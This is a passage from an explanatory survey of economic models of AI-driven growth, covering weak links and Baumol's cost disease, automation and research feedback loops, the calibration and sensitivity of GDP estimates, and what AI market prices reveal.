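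output after ÷ output before = (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ))

At σ = 1, output can grow without limit. It rises by another 58 percent each time the cost of that fifth falls to a tenth of its previous level. At σ = 0.5, the first such fall adds 34 percent, the next adds 11 percent, and all later ones together add 5 percent.

| σ | A fifth of work free | A third of work free | A third free, but the inputs it releases stay idle |
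| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near 0 | +25% | +50% | 0 |
| 0.3 | +38% | +78% | +19% |
| 0.5 | +56% | +125% | +50% |
| 0.75 | +144% | +406% | +238% |
| 1 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The last column uses a formula from Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They assume that cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP, set σ at 0.3, and conclude that making all of this work free would raise GDP by only 18 percent (their formula gives 19). This figure is not a ceiling, because the calculation holds the output of all other work fixed, so the tens of millions of displaced workers produce nothing. If they moved to other jobs and were as productive as the people already in them, and the capital stock stayed the same, the gain would be 48 percent. The 78 percent in the table also requires capital to adjust.

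### Baumol's cost disease

A barber gives about as many haircuts an hour as in 1950. Barbers earn much more than they did then, because otherwise they would take jobs in industries where productivity has risen. Haircuts have therefore become more expensive relative to televisions, but people still buy haircuts. The economist William Baumol described this pattern, now called Baumol's cost disease, in the 1960s.

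Growth slows as spending shifts towards the industries that improve least. Suppose productivity rises by 10 percent a year in one half of the economy and not at all in the other, and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 0.5. Overall productivity grows by about 5 percent a year at first. After 30 years, the fast half is still improving by 10 percent a year and its costs have fallen by 94 percent, but it accounts for only 19 percent of spending, so overall productivity growth is just under 2 percent.

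Computers have followed this pattern. Jones and Tonetti note that a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of US business income that goes to the owners of computers and other information technology is lower than it was before the dot-com boom. It rose from 3.7 percent to about 4.3 percent around 2000, during the boom, and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Because that rise didn't last, today's rising spending on AI doesn't show that the pattern has ended.

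The evidence for a particular value of σ is weaker. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 because estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour mostly run from 0.3 to 0.7. In their model σ must be lower than that elasticity, because firms can replace people with machines within a task as well as shift between tasks. Korinek and colleagues chose 0.5, a value that goes back to a study of three broad groups of occupations, and they mention other estimates above 1. All of these estimates come from much smaller changes than a third of all work becoming free. People might find ways around a bottleneck once it became expensive enough, which would make the long-run elasticity higher.

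### The weak-links model

Jones and Tonetti call the scarce tasks weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

In the model, people or machines can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Machines get better at a given task faster than people do, so more tasks switch to machines over time. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on research, which produces ideas that improve the machines. Better machines raise output, which pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti call this loop a flywheel.

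To calibrate their model, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how much work machines had taken over in the past. They asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one. By these estimates, machines did 33 percent of tasks in American business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Combining the estimates with official productivity data, they find that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If firms had automated nothing further after 1950, at least 87 percent of later TFP growth would not have occurred.

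These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's figures for the speed of automation. If automation had proceeded at half that speed, the lower bound would drop from 3.6 points to 0.1.

Jones and Tonetti then run the model forward in two versions. In the first, which continues the historical pattern, growth rises from about 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. The second assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. This second version starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent a year. Actual growth has averaged less than that since, so the version's dates are already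 too early.

These numbers hardly depend on what happens in the very long run. Growth explodes if machines can do everything, but if people always have to do 3 percent of tasks, it eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 percent a year. In the historical version, these two economies are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

The model also gives a rule of thumb for how much automation fast growth needs. When labour's share of income is stable,

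growth in output per person ≈ improvement by people + (automation rate ÷ (1 − σ))

where the automation rate is the share of the tasks still done by people that switches to machines each year. Their historical version starts at 1.7 percent and the computer version at 4 percent. With σ at 0.3 and people improving by 0.5 percent a year, the rule implies these rates:

- growth of 10 percent a year needs an automation rate of 6.7 percent
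- growth of 15 percent needs about 10 percent
- growth of 30 percent needs about 21 percent

Weak links don't rule out double-digit growth, but reaching it would require automation to run at about four times its historical rate and to continue as the remaining tasks get harder.

### Machines that replace nearly all workers

Automating production is one route to explosive growth. In today's economy, doubling the number of machines without adding workers raises output by only about a third. If machines could do all the work of production, twice as many machines would produce twice as much, including twice as many new machines. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a review of the theory, concludes that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even if people still did all the research.

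How dramatically depends on how fast machines can pay for their own replacements:

growth of capital = (investment share × output per dollar of capital) − depreciation

The US capital stock is worth about 3.5 years of GDP. If the economy invests 20 percent of its output and capital loses 5 percent of its value a year, a fully automated economy with that ratio would grow by 0.2 ÷ 3.5 − 0.05, or 0.7 percent a year. For it to grow by 15 percent a year, each dollar of capital would have to produce a dollar of output every year. A rack of AI chips rented out at advertised prices earns more than that, but only while such racks are scarce and there are people and businesses to use them. Full automation would itself raise output per dollar of capital, and people might invest more, but very fast growth would still require machines that are much more productive than today's average.

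*GATE* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, models this route. In the model, companies invest in computing power to train and run AI. The amount of computing power, adjusted for better chips and software, determines the share of tasks that AI can do. More automation raises output, and Epoch AI calls the result an automation feedback loop. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model, stresses that it lets the economy accumulate labour as it already accumulates machines.

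The model's default settings produce world growth of 23 percent in 2027, according to *Techno prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast in which two economists discuss the model. World growth is now around 3 percent, so that is almost certainly wrong. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that when the model includes more friction, such as uncertain investors and workers who take time to change jobs, world growth is still 12 percent by the time AI has automated 40 percent of tasks. That is about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak.

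That result deserves more attention than the date because it doesn't depend on when automation arrives. But those East Asian economies were catching up with richer ones by adopting existing technology. Nobody knows how much computing power it takes to automate 40 percent of tasks, or whether computing power is the main obstacle for jobs like plumbing.

### AI that automates research

The other route is through ideas. Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, and software that is twice as good gets twice as much research done. Suppose also that improvements get harder to find, so each doubling in quality takes 1.5 times as much research as the last. If one doubling takes 12 months, the next takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months, the one after that takes under 7, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Economists call this a singularity. In reality some limit would stop this, but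 progress could be extremely fast until then. If each doubling instead takes three times as much research as the last, the doublings take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives the general condition for explosive growth in an economy with several kinds of research. Better technology in one field speeds up research in others, and higher output funds more research. Growth explodes if these two feedbacks together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

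Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't change this result if automation advances fast enough. The formula for free tasks helps to explain why. Bottlenecks make the early gains from automation smaller and the later ones larger. At σ = 0.5, if everything machines do is free, halving the share of work that people still do quadruples output, so going from 10 percent to 5 percent multiplies output by as much as going from 100 percent to 50 percent.

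The speed of research is a more serious problem for this route. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two identical factories make twice as many goods, but two research teams that do the same work don't make twice as many discoveries. In the example with doublings, if twice as much research speeds up progress by only 41 percent, the second doubling takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 1.41 = 12.8 months instead of 9, and growth does not explode. Trammell's title says only that these constraints "could delay" a singularity, and the evidence on how well thousands of AI researchers can divide up work is too thin to support a stronger claim.

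### Why research adds so little by 2030

Anton Korinek co-wrote both the paper whose model reaches a singularity in six years and the Anthropic scenarios, in which faster research raises the stock of ideas by at most 0.6 percent by 2030. The two models include different feedbacks.

In the Anthropic model, the economy spends a given share of GDP on research, so AI increases research by making the economy larger. If GDP is 5 percent higher, ideas arrive at most 5 percent faster, which would raise TFP growth from 1 percent a year to 1.05 percent. In the extreme scenario, research input ends up about a third larger, which would eventually raise the stock of ideas by 10 percent, but most of that increase would take decades. Even if research had been a third larger throughout 2024–2030, the stock of ideas would be less than 3 percent higher at the end.

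This is a standard semi-endogenous growth model, in which a bigger research effort raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. The modellers set AI's capability in advance and no discovery inside the model can change it, so AI can't improve AI. Korinek and colleagues say that the model omits important feedbacks between research and automation and can't produce an explosion, so they regard the small effect as a probable lower bound.

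There is now some direct evidence of the missing loop. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the independent evaluator METR (2026) used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of this speedup probably comes from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

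So a model without such a loop omits a real effect. But METR measured progress on tasks with clear goals at one AI company. Its estimate doesn't cover research on batteries or medicines, and one doubling of speed can't show whether the next will take more or less time.

It is also not a direct estimate of the effect on GDP. In Korinek and colleagues' model, faster AI progress would mostly change the inputs that describe what AI can do. If it doubled the logarithmic gain on each task in the middle scenario, AI would cut costs by 59 percent instead of 36. With the same adoption and everyone employed, the GDP gain would then be about 12 percent instead of about 9. Faster progress would matter more if it also let AI do many more kinds of work or led firms to use it sooner.

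### What comes from theory and what comes from data

Explosive growth is possible in theory. Moll and Imas, who don't expect it, write that nothing in standard growth theory keeps growth below 10 percent, and that a slightly extended undergraduate model produces explosive growth from innocent-looking inputs. Theory can't supply the speed, and the models derive it from very different sources.

| Result | What drives it | Where that comes from |
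| --- | --- | --- |
| Income 13% above trend in 2060 (Jones and Tonetti) | Machines improve 3.6 points a year faster than people | Productivity data and a chatbot's account of past automation |
| Infinite income before 2060 (Jones and Tonetti) | Machines improve 9.5 points a year faster than people | The record of one industry, applied to all of them |
| World growth of 12% once AI has automated 40% of tasks (Epoch AI) | The computing power needed to automate each share of tasks | Judgement about future AI |
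| Singularity within six years (Davidson and colleagues) | Full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere | An assumption, combined with trends in AI progress |
| At most 0.6% more ideas by 2030 (Korinek and colleagues) | Research spending that rises only with GDP | A modelling choice, combined with evidence that ideas are getting harder to find |

More data support the estimates of slow growth, partly because these estimates rely on the disputed assumption that the future will resemble the period the data come from.

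Jones and Tonetti's historical version is also close to explosive growth. In their model, growth explodes if the overall strength of the feedback from output to ideas and back exceeds 1. This strength is 0.95 in the historical version and 2.06 in the computer version. If ideas improved machines only 6 or 7 percent more strongly than Jones and Tonetti assume, growth would explode in the historical version too, though not for a very long time.

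### Moll and Imas's five conditions

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI could push growth to something like 10 to 15 percent a year. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has written that 30 percent or more is possible within the decade. Moll and Imas consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, although they expect AI's capabilities to keep exploding. They argue that five things would all have to be true:

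1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, instead of on messy jobs, scarce physical inputs or services they want from a person.
3. Someone can buy the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
4. AI doesn't cause cyber incidents that destroy a lot of economic value.
5. AI automates research and development, and technology improves explosively as a result.

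The second condition is Baumol's cost disease again, and it is probably the hardest to meet. If people prefer a human nurse or teacher, better AI can't remove that bottleneck. The fourth condition is less obvious. Jones argues that weak links may bring AI's risks forward while delaying its benefits, because someone who damages a single link, such as the financial system, can do enormous harm.

The list somewhat overstates the case. The five conditions aren't independent, since AI that can do research could also help to automate everything else. If they were independent and each had a 60 percent chance, all five would hold only 8 percent of the time. The fifth may not be necessary, because in theory automating production can be enough. The arithmetic on capital supports a weaker version, in which machines have to become far more productive by some means.

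Moll and Imas suggest growth of 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, and say that even this would be massive. They call it an illustration, not a forecast, and don't derive it from a model. By Jones and Tonetti's rule, this growth rate corresponds to automating about 2.5 to 3 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, nearly twice the historical rate.

Moll has also put money on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet on whether US GDP per person will grow by at least 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033. Growth counts only from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession wouldn't qualify. Moll and one other person staked $240,000 against $60,000 from three people on the other side, including the philosopher William MacAskill. At those odds, the fast-growth side breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20 percent, so its members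 needn't think explosive growth is likely.

### The reply from those who expect more

The best reply is that economists infer bottlenecks from a past in which nothing could replace human thinking. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) lists what Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out. In the model, new ideas improve machines on every task according to a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would direct research at whatever bottleneck had become most expensive. The model has no separate stock of AI workers that firms could expand by buying more chips. It also assumes that AI won't change how hard ideas are to find, although AI may help scientists search and combine earlier work. Coey concedes that suggesting such changes is far easier than building a model with them.

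The point about directed research is especially strong because Baumol's cost disease makes scarce work expensive, and entrepreneurs most want to automate expensive work. Epoch AI adds that modellers who have to keep adding bottlenecks to get modest growth may be choosing assumptions to produce that result.

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) gives some support to both sides. In its model, AI learns each task from data generated by economic activity. If capital can accumulate, growth eventually explodes even if tasks are poor substitutes for each other. But with a fixed capital stock, the share of tasks that people do shrinks ever more slowly, so the last ones would take a long time to automate. If that share were inversely proportional to the number of years passed, the automation rate, measured against the tasks people still do, would be 10 percent in year 10, 5 percent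 in year 20 and 2.5 percent in year 40.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about how fast machines will take over the remaining work. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post responding to a talk by Jones, predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 because automation will come earlier than he considers. If weak links are as strong as Jones and Tonetti assume, growth that fast would require automating about a fifth of the remaining human tasks every year. So far, the share of US work hours in which people use generative AI has been rising by a little over one percentage point a year, and in many of those hours AI is helping with tasks people still do themselves.

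## Choosing the numbers: calibration and sensitivity analysis

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution across tasks at 0.3, and Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5. Both teams took their values from other research that seemed to suit their models, rather than estimating them from data on AI. Macroeconomists choose many of their numbers this way and call the practice calibration. How far to trust a large estimate of a GDP effect depends on where the model's numbers came from and how much the estimate changes when they are varied.

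### Calibration step by step

A textbook chapter, *Empirical strategies and quantitative macroeconomics*, calibrates a small model of what happens to GDP when the government spends more. The steps are roughly these:

1. Fix some parameters from other studies. Research on tax changes suggests that people work about 0.5 percent more when their take-home wage temporarily rises by 1 percent, so people in the model do the same.
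2. Choose others so that the model reproduces selected facts. Annual investment is 7.6 percent of the capital stock, and the capital stock is worth 3.3 years of GDP. The modeller picks the rates of depreciation and saving that produce those ratios.
3. Simulate. Raise government spending in the model and record what GDP does.
4. Compare the answer with evidence that played no part in choosing the parameters.

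In this model, people work more when the government spends more because they have to pay for it in taxes. Over three years, an extra dollar of spending adds almost nothing to GDP, whereas studies of US military spending find an increase of roughly 70 cents to $1. So the model fails step 4, which shows that people working more to pay their taxes can't explain the real effect.

The chapter also checks step 1 against evidence from lottery winners, who cut their annual earnings by about $2.30 for every $100 they win. This implies a labour supply parameter of 2.1, close to the value of 2 from the tax studies. The agreement is reassuring because the two kinds of evidence have little in common.

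In estimation, by contrast, the economist treats the model as a full account of the data and looks for the parameter values that make what was observed most likely. This gives a margin of error for each parameter. But an error in one equation, such as the one for how governments decide what to spend, can spread to the other estimates. Wang (2024), in *Quantitative Macroeconomics*, describes estimation and calibration as complementary. Economists can't yet estimate parameters for the AI of 2030 because there are no data on it.

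### The thermometer defence

Kydland and Prescott (1994), in *The Computational Experiment*, compare a model economy to a thermometer. Its maker marks 0 where the mercury stands in ice water and 100 where it stands in boiling water, and relies on mercury expanding about evenly in between. Similarly, an economist adjusts a model until it gives roughly the right answers to questions with known answers, and then uses it to answer a new one. Kydland and Prescott see little point in searching for the parameters that best fit the data, since every model is false and enough data would reject any of them. They judge a model only in relation to the question it is meant to answer.

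Their defence requires a theory that has already given reliable answers to the same class of questions. They think standard growth theory meets this condition for business cycles and taxes, but say it "fails spectacularly" on economic development. No theory has such a record on machines taking over a large part of office work. A theory can fail outside the range where it has been tested, just as a mercury thermometer marked at 0 and 100 degrees works well at 50 but not at 400, where the mercury has boiled.

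Hansen and Heckman (1996), in *The Empirical Foundations of Calibration*, object to step 1. They doubt that studies of people and firms can readily supply the numbers for macroeconomic models. They want economists to report routinely how uncertain their parameters are and how much the results depend on the model's design. Browning, Hansen and Heckman, in *Micro data and general equilibrium models*, examine the mismatch between the models economists use to evaluate national policies and the models used to produce the microeconomic evidence.

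The elasticity of 0.5 is a good example of the problem. It comes from a study of three broad groups of occupations, but Korinek and colleagues apply it to single performances of a task, including performances of the same task. Their model therefore assumes that a contract review by AI and one by a person are as hard to substitute for each other as two broad groups of occupations, which can't be right for most contracts.

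The error probably does little harm here. In the first-order equations, raising the elasticity from 0.25 to 1 increases the output gain in the middle scenario only from 8.4 to 9.0 percent. The same change would matter enormously if AI made a fifth of all work free.

### Where one model's numbers come from

Korinek and colleagues give a source for every parameter, so the ones that matter most for GDP are easy to sort by source. Cells with three values show the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios.

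| | Parameter | Value | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measured | Labour share of income | 60% | Conventional US figure |
| | Workers in cognitive jobs | 62.4% | Household survey, 2025 |
| | Work AI affects, mid-2026 | 14% | Records of how people use Claude |
| | Share of that work done with AI, mid-2026 | 10% | Judgement, based on surveys of firms |
| Borrowed | Elasticity of substitution across tasks | 0.5 | Study of three occupation groups |
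| | Elasticity of capital supply | 3 | Half the value from a study of wealth |
| Assumed | Work AI affects, 2030 | 20%, 30%, 50% | Range of expert ratings |
| | Share of that work done with AI, 2030 | 20%, 40%, 60% | Scenario |
| | Cost saving, 2030 | 26%, 36%, 55% | Scenario |
| | Share of AI use that is automation | 50%, 75%, 90% | Scenario |
| | New tasks per automated task | 0.5, 0.25, 0 | Scenario |

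The figure for current use is only partly measured. The modellers started from surveys of how many firms use AI, then lowered the figure to 10 percent because those firms use it for few of their tasks. Multiplying this by the 14 percent implies that people do 1.4 percent of the economy's work with AI. Workers report using generative AI in 6.3 percent of their hours. The two figures needn't match, since an hour with AI can include plenty of ordinary work, but the choice of starting point changes how much growth the middle scenario requires. To reach its 12 percent by 2030, use would have to grow more than eightfold from 1.4 percent, but less than double from 6.3 percent.

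The assumed values have some basis in evidence. About half of the use of Claude's chat service already looks like automation, as does about three-quarters of the use by software that connects to Claude directly. A ratio of one new task for every two automated ones is close to US experience from 1987 to 2017. But these facts describe the past, and even the cost saving in mid-2026 is an assumption, set at 26, 30 or 36 percent depending on the scenario. An estimate based on conversations with Claude would be about 80 percent.

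### Fitting the present

All three scenarios start from the same mid-2026 figures for the amount of work AI affects and the share of that work done with AI. Their GDP paths differ by no more than a few tenths of a percent until mid-2026, but by 2030 the GDP gain ranges from 1.6 to 32.4 percent.

The scenarios fit 2026 equally well because the modellers choose the 2030 values first and then calculate how steep a curve has to be to connect them to today's. A scenario with 90 percent adoption would fit just as well. The modellers also calibrate the labour market carefully, so the model reproduces the fact that 22 percent of unemployed Americans find a job each month, and that about one in seven of those who do moves between cognitive and other work. This helps in working out what happens to displaced workers, but not in estimating how many workers AI will displace.

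*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) calibrates a model in which an improvement in AI that spreads over seven years reduces paid hours by at most 0.23 percent. US data to early 2026 show no clear difference in job losses or new jobs between industries more and less exposed to AI. The model predicts this, but the data would look the same if AI had no effect on payrolls.

The data did, however, rule out a sudden improvement of the same size if existing products take time to reach more customers. That would have cut hours by about 4.6 percent, and Esposito and Zhang see no such break. In another test, they changed both how fast AI spreads and how fast products expand. If AI had spread in two years and products had expanded slowly, hours would have fallen by 1 to 2 percent, which they think would also have shown up in the data.

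### One number at a time

The simplest sensitivity analysis changes one parameter and holds the rest fixed. Korinek and colleagues do this for the supply of capital and for wage rigidity, meaning how slowly the pay of cognitive workers falls when employers need fewer of them. In the extreme scenario, going from fully flexible wages to very rigid ones lowers the GDP gain from 37 to 29 percent. The same change moves cognitive wages from 42 percent below their no-AI path to 3 percent above it, and raises unemployment among cognitive workers from 2.6 to 24 percent. A rough guess for wage rigidity could therefore be good enough for estimating GDP, but not for estimating how cognitive workers fare.

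Changing one number at a time can miss the worst combinations. If only the elasticity of capital supply falls, from 3 to 1, labour income in the middle scenario ends up lower by about 1.4 percent of GDP. The loss is 4.3 percent of GDP if, in addition, automation makes up 90 percent of AI use, no new tasks appear, and displaced workers find it harder to change occupation. GDP is still 7.2 percent higher in that case.

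### What 10,980 adults expect

Joint sensitivity analysis changes several parameters at once. Korinek and colleagues had the polling company Morning Consult ask 10,980 US adults in August 2026 what they expected from AI, and converted the answers into parameters. The last column below gives the result of the task formula with a labour share of 0.6. In the first three rows, the inputs that don't vary stay at their medians. With every input at its median, the TFP gain is 4.6 percent.

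| Input for 2030 | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | TFP gain, lower to upper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of work AI can do | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 2.1% to 6.2% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 2.6% to 7.1% |
| Fall in the logarithm of cost | 0.09 | 0.44 | 1.02 | 1.0% to 10.8% |
| All three together | | | | 0.2% to 22% |

The last row comes from

0.6 × 0.20 × 0.22 × 0.09 = 0.002

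0.6 × 0.59 × 0.61 × 1.02 = 0.220

The two results differ by a factor of about 90, and more than half of that (in logarithms) comes from disagreement about the saving.

This is a first-order illustration, not a confidence interval. The quartiles describe how much people disagree rather than how wrong they are likely to be. The combinations are also rare, since only one person in 64 would be in the bottom quarter on all three answers if the answers were unrelated. The first-order formula is also inaccurate for gains this large. The exact version gives about 18 instead of 22, in the same logarithmic units.

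Running each person's own answers through the model avoids combining extremes that hardly anyone believes in. For the 3,259 people who answered all five questions about 2030, the middle half of the GDP gains runs from 3 to 19 percent. The two artificial combinations of extremes give gains of about 1.5 and 41 percent when run through the exact equations with everyone employed and the median answer on automation.

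The wording of the questions also matters. The savings question was about "today's AI" on a task that suits it, but the model uses the answer for 2030. The capability question listed eight tasks, from business emails to a Nobel-level discovery. Answers about this list imply that the median worker in a cognitive job expects AI to be able to do 71 percent of cognitive work by 2030. When the same group was asked about their own working hours, the median answer was 27 percent. Using 27 percent would cut the median TFP gain from 4.6 to 1.8 percent.

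### Monte Carlo analysis

A Monte Carlo analysis gives each input a range of possible values and their probabilities. A computer draws a value for every input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The results form a distribution, which might show a 10 percent chance that the gain exceeds some figure.

The hard part is deciding which inputs move together. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that the work AI affects, adoption and the log cost saving each have a 25 percent chance of taking the modest scenario's value, a 50 percent chance of taking the substantial scenario's and a 25 percent chance of taking the extreme scenario's. If the three are independent, the average TFP gain is 3.9 percent, and the chance of getting the extreme scenario's 14.4 percent is 1 in 64. If they always move together, the average is 5.4 percent and the chance is 1 in 4. Some connection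 seems likely, since better AI could do more kinds of work, save more on each and spread faster, but nobody has good data on how strong it is.

### What must be true for a 3 percent gain

Break-even analysis starts from a result and works backwards to the inputs it requires, so it needs no probabilities. For TFP to rise by 3 percent, the product of the share of work AI affects, the adoption share and the log saving must be 0.03 ÷ 0.6 = 0.05. This table shows the adoption share needed to reach that product.

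| Work AI affects | Cost saving of 26% | Cost saving of 36% | Cost saving of 55% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 83% | 56% | 31% |
| 30% | 56% | 37% | 21% |
| 50% | 33% | 22% | 13% |

With a time saving of 55 percent, people would need to do only about 6.3 percent of the economy's work with AI, which is the share of hours in which Americans already use it. Carollo and colleagues find only small effects on productivity so far, so either the average saving is much lower than 55 percent or much of the saved time isn't becoming output.

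Recent trends imply that people will use AI for 11 to 15 percent of work hours at the start of 2030. If each hour spent using AI counts as an hour of work done with it, a 3 percent gain would require an average time saving of 28 to 37 percent. Acemoglu's average from early trials was 27 percent. The gain is therefore possible, but only if savings across all that work are at least as large as in the trials and the saved time becomes output.

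### A digital currency worth 3 percent of GDP

The same questions apply outside AI. In *The macroeconomics of central bank issued digital currencies*, a Bank of England working paper, Barrdear and Kumhof (2016) calculate that a new kind of money could permanently raise GDP by almost 3 percent. Everyone could hold this electronic money directly with the central bank, which would pay interest on it, and ordinary banks would continue to operate. The gain is about as large as the direct benefit Fogel found for America's railroads.

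The gain comes through three channels:

- **Interest rates.** The central bank issues the currency in exchange for government bonds. Private investors are left with fewer bonds, and real interest rates fall, so firms invest more.
- **Taxes.** The government saves on interest and can cut taxes that discourage work and investment. If the currency paid 1 percentage point less than the bonds it replaced, the saving would be 0.3 percent of GDP a year.
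- **Payments.** People have more money available for transactions, which lowers the cost of making them. In the model this cost works like a tax.

All of this assumes that the central bank issues currency worth 30 percent of GDP. Barrdear and Kumhof chose that amount because it is loosely similar to the size of the bond purchases that several central banks had made in the decade before, and they don't try to find the best amount. If the effect is proportional, issuing currency worth 10 percent of GDP would raise GDP by about 1 percent.

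The estimated GDP effect depends heavily on how much interest rates respond. A rough calculation can use the 11.5 percent rental rate and 40 percent capital share from the AI model and assume that income shares stay constant. On that basis, a fall of a quarter of a percentage point in real interest rates would raise GDP by about 1.5 percent in the long run, and a fall of a tenth of a point would raise it by about 0.6 percent. Few economists would be confident of predicting which of the two falls would occur. The tax channel depends on the interest rate that the currency pays, and the payments channel depends on how well the currency replaces bank deposits.

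Barrdear and Kumhof calibrated their model to the United States before the 2008 financial crisis, an economy with no central bank digital currency. They note that no country had ever had one, so they had very little evidence to draw on. Matching the model to the old economy can't show how people would react to the new money. The model also excludes bank runs, and the estimated 3 percent rise in GDP compares two settled economies, so it leaves out any problems during the transition. The result is a reason to study the idea, but it would be a poor basis for a budget.

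### Incredible certitude

The economist Charles Manski calls exact predictions "incredible certitude" when they rest on assumptions nobody can support. One of his examples is the official US practice of giving a single number for a bill's effect on the budget over ten years. He calls precise but incompatible answers from different studies "dueling certitudes", a description that fits Acemoglu's 0.66 percent and Aghion and Bunel's 6.8 percent.

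The 8.3 percent in the middle scenario is also more precise than its inputs. The share of work AI affects is rounded to 0.3, which could mean anything from 0.25 to 0.35, and adoption is rounded to 0.4, which could mean anything from 0.35 to 0.45. Varying only these two inputs over those ranges gives a first-order output gain of 6.3 to 11.3 percent.

Korinek and colleagues reasonably reply that they hope to turn arguments about AI and the economy into "disagreements about a few measurable parameters". Because they published their equations and sources, anyone can find out which assumptions the 8.3 percent depends on. Critics cannot do that with an unexplained claim that AI will add 8 percent to GDP.

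But publishing the parameters shows readers only the assumptions that have a parameter. The modellers also built an online tool that lets anyone change the inputs, but no setting shows how GDP would change if AI sped up its own development or set off a financial crisis, because the model includes neither effect.

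## What market prices can and cannot add

Modellers can replace some of their guesses with market prices for AI, which customers and investors update every day. The price a company charges to run an AI model is evidence about today's costs, while its share price mostly reflects profits it hasn't earned yet.

| Market data | What they inform | What they leave out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prices of AI services, chips and memory | What AI costs today | The human time that goes with it |
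| Revenues, computing capacity and amount of use | How much AI people use today | Whether output rises as a result |
| Share prices | Expected profits | Gains and losses to everyone else |
| Interest rates | Expected growth, among much else | Which cause moved them |

### What AI costs today

AI companies usually charge businesses by the token, roughly a fragment of a word. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, tracked the cheapest model at each level of performance on standard tests. At a fixed level, the price per token fell by a factor of about 35 a year. Answers also became about 2.2 times as long each year, so the cost of an answer fell by a factor of about 16 a year.

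Even a fall that large may barely change the saving on a task. Suppose a task takes either $50 of a worker's time, or $2 of AI and $30 of a worker's time to check the result. Using AI saves 36 percent. If the AI becomes 94 percent cheaper, it costs 12 cents, and the saving rises only to about 40 percent. Now suppose another task takes either $50 of a worker's time or $60 of AI with no checking. The worker is cheaper before the price falls, but afterward AI does the task for under $4. So falling prices probably do more to widen the range of work worth giving to AI than to raise the saving on work it already does.

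The prices of computing's inputs can move in opposite directions. Soto and colleagues show that leading AI chips have become cheaper per unit of computing power and per unit of memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can read and write data). They track the price of memory itself with South Korean export prices, because two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, supply about 70 percent of the world's DRAM. By this measure, memory has become several times more expensive in a year, so a modeller who looked only at AI chips would overstate how fast computing is getting cheaper.

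Soto and colleagues chose not to publish a series for token prices. Large customers may pay less than the posted rate, and a better model can cost more per token but use fewer tokens for the same task. Korinek and McKelvey's index partly deals with the second problem. But it uses posted prices for the cheapest models, and a customer who always buys the newest model may see no fall in price.

### An industry that grows by 2,000 percent a year

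Korinek and McKelvey estimate that US output of AI grew by more than 2,000 percent in 2024 and again in 2025. They started from the electricity that data centres use, worked out how many hours each type of chip ran, and multiplied the hours by rental rates. This gave spending on AI computing of $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. Computing capacity roughly tripled each year. They then adjusted for quality, separately for running models and for developing them. The factors for 2024 are:

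| | Running models | Training and research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth before the quality adjustment | × 2.45 (spending) | × 3.1 (capacity) |
| Quality adjustment | × 16 (cheaper answers) | × 2.8 (better training methods) |
| Growth in output | × 39 | × 8.8 |

The average of 39 and 8.8 is 23.9, which is growth of 2,290 percent. Korinek and McKelvey weight the two equally because they have almost no data on how companies divide their computing, and anecdotes suggest a roughly even split. If running models took 30 percent of computing, growth would be about 1,700 percent, and at 70 percent it would be about 2,900 percent.

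Korinek and McKelvey also calculate an "AI GDP", as if all AI activity took place on an island that imports electricity and labour and exports AI services. The island's GDP in 2025 was $251 billion, close to the revenue of US passenger airlines. In 2023 dollars, adjusted for quality, it was $31.2 trillion, about the size of the whole US economy. Actual spending and income were far smaller, because prices fell nearly as fast as quality-adjusted output grew.

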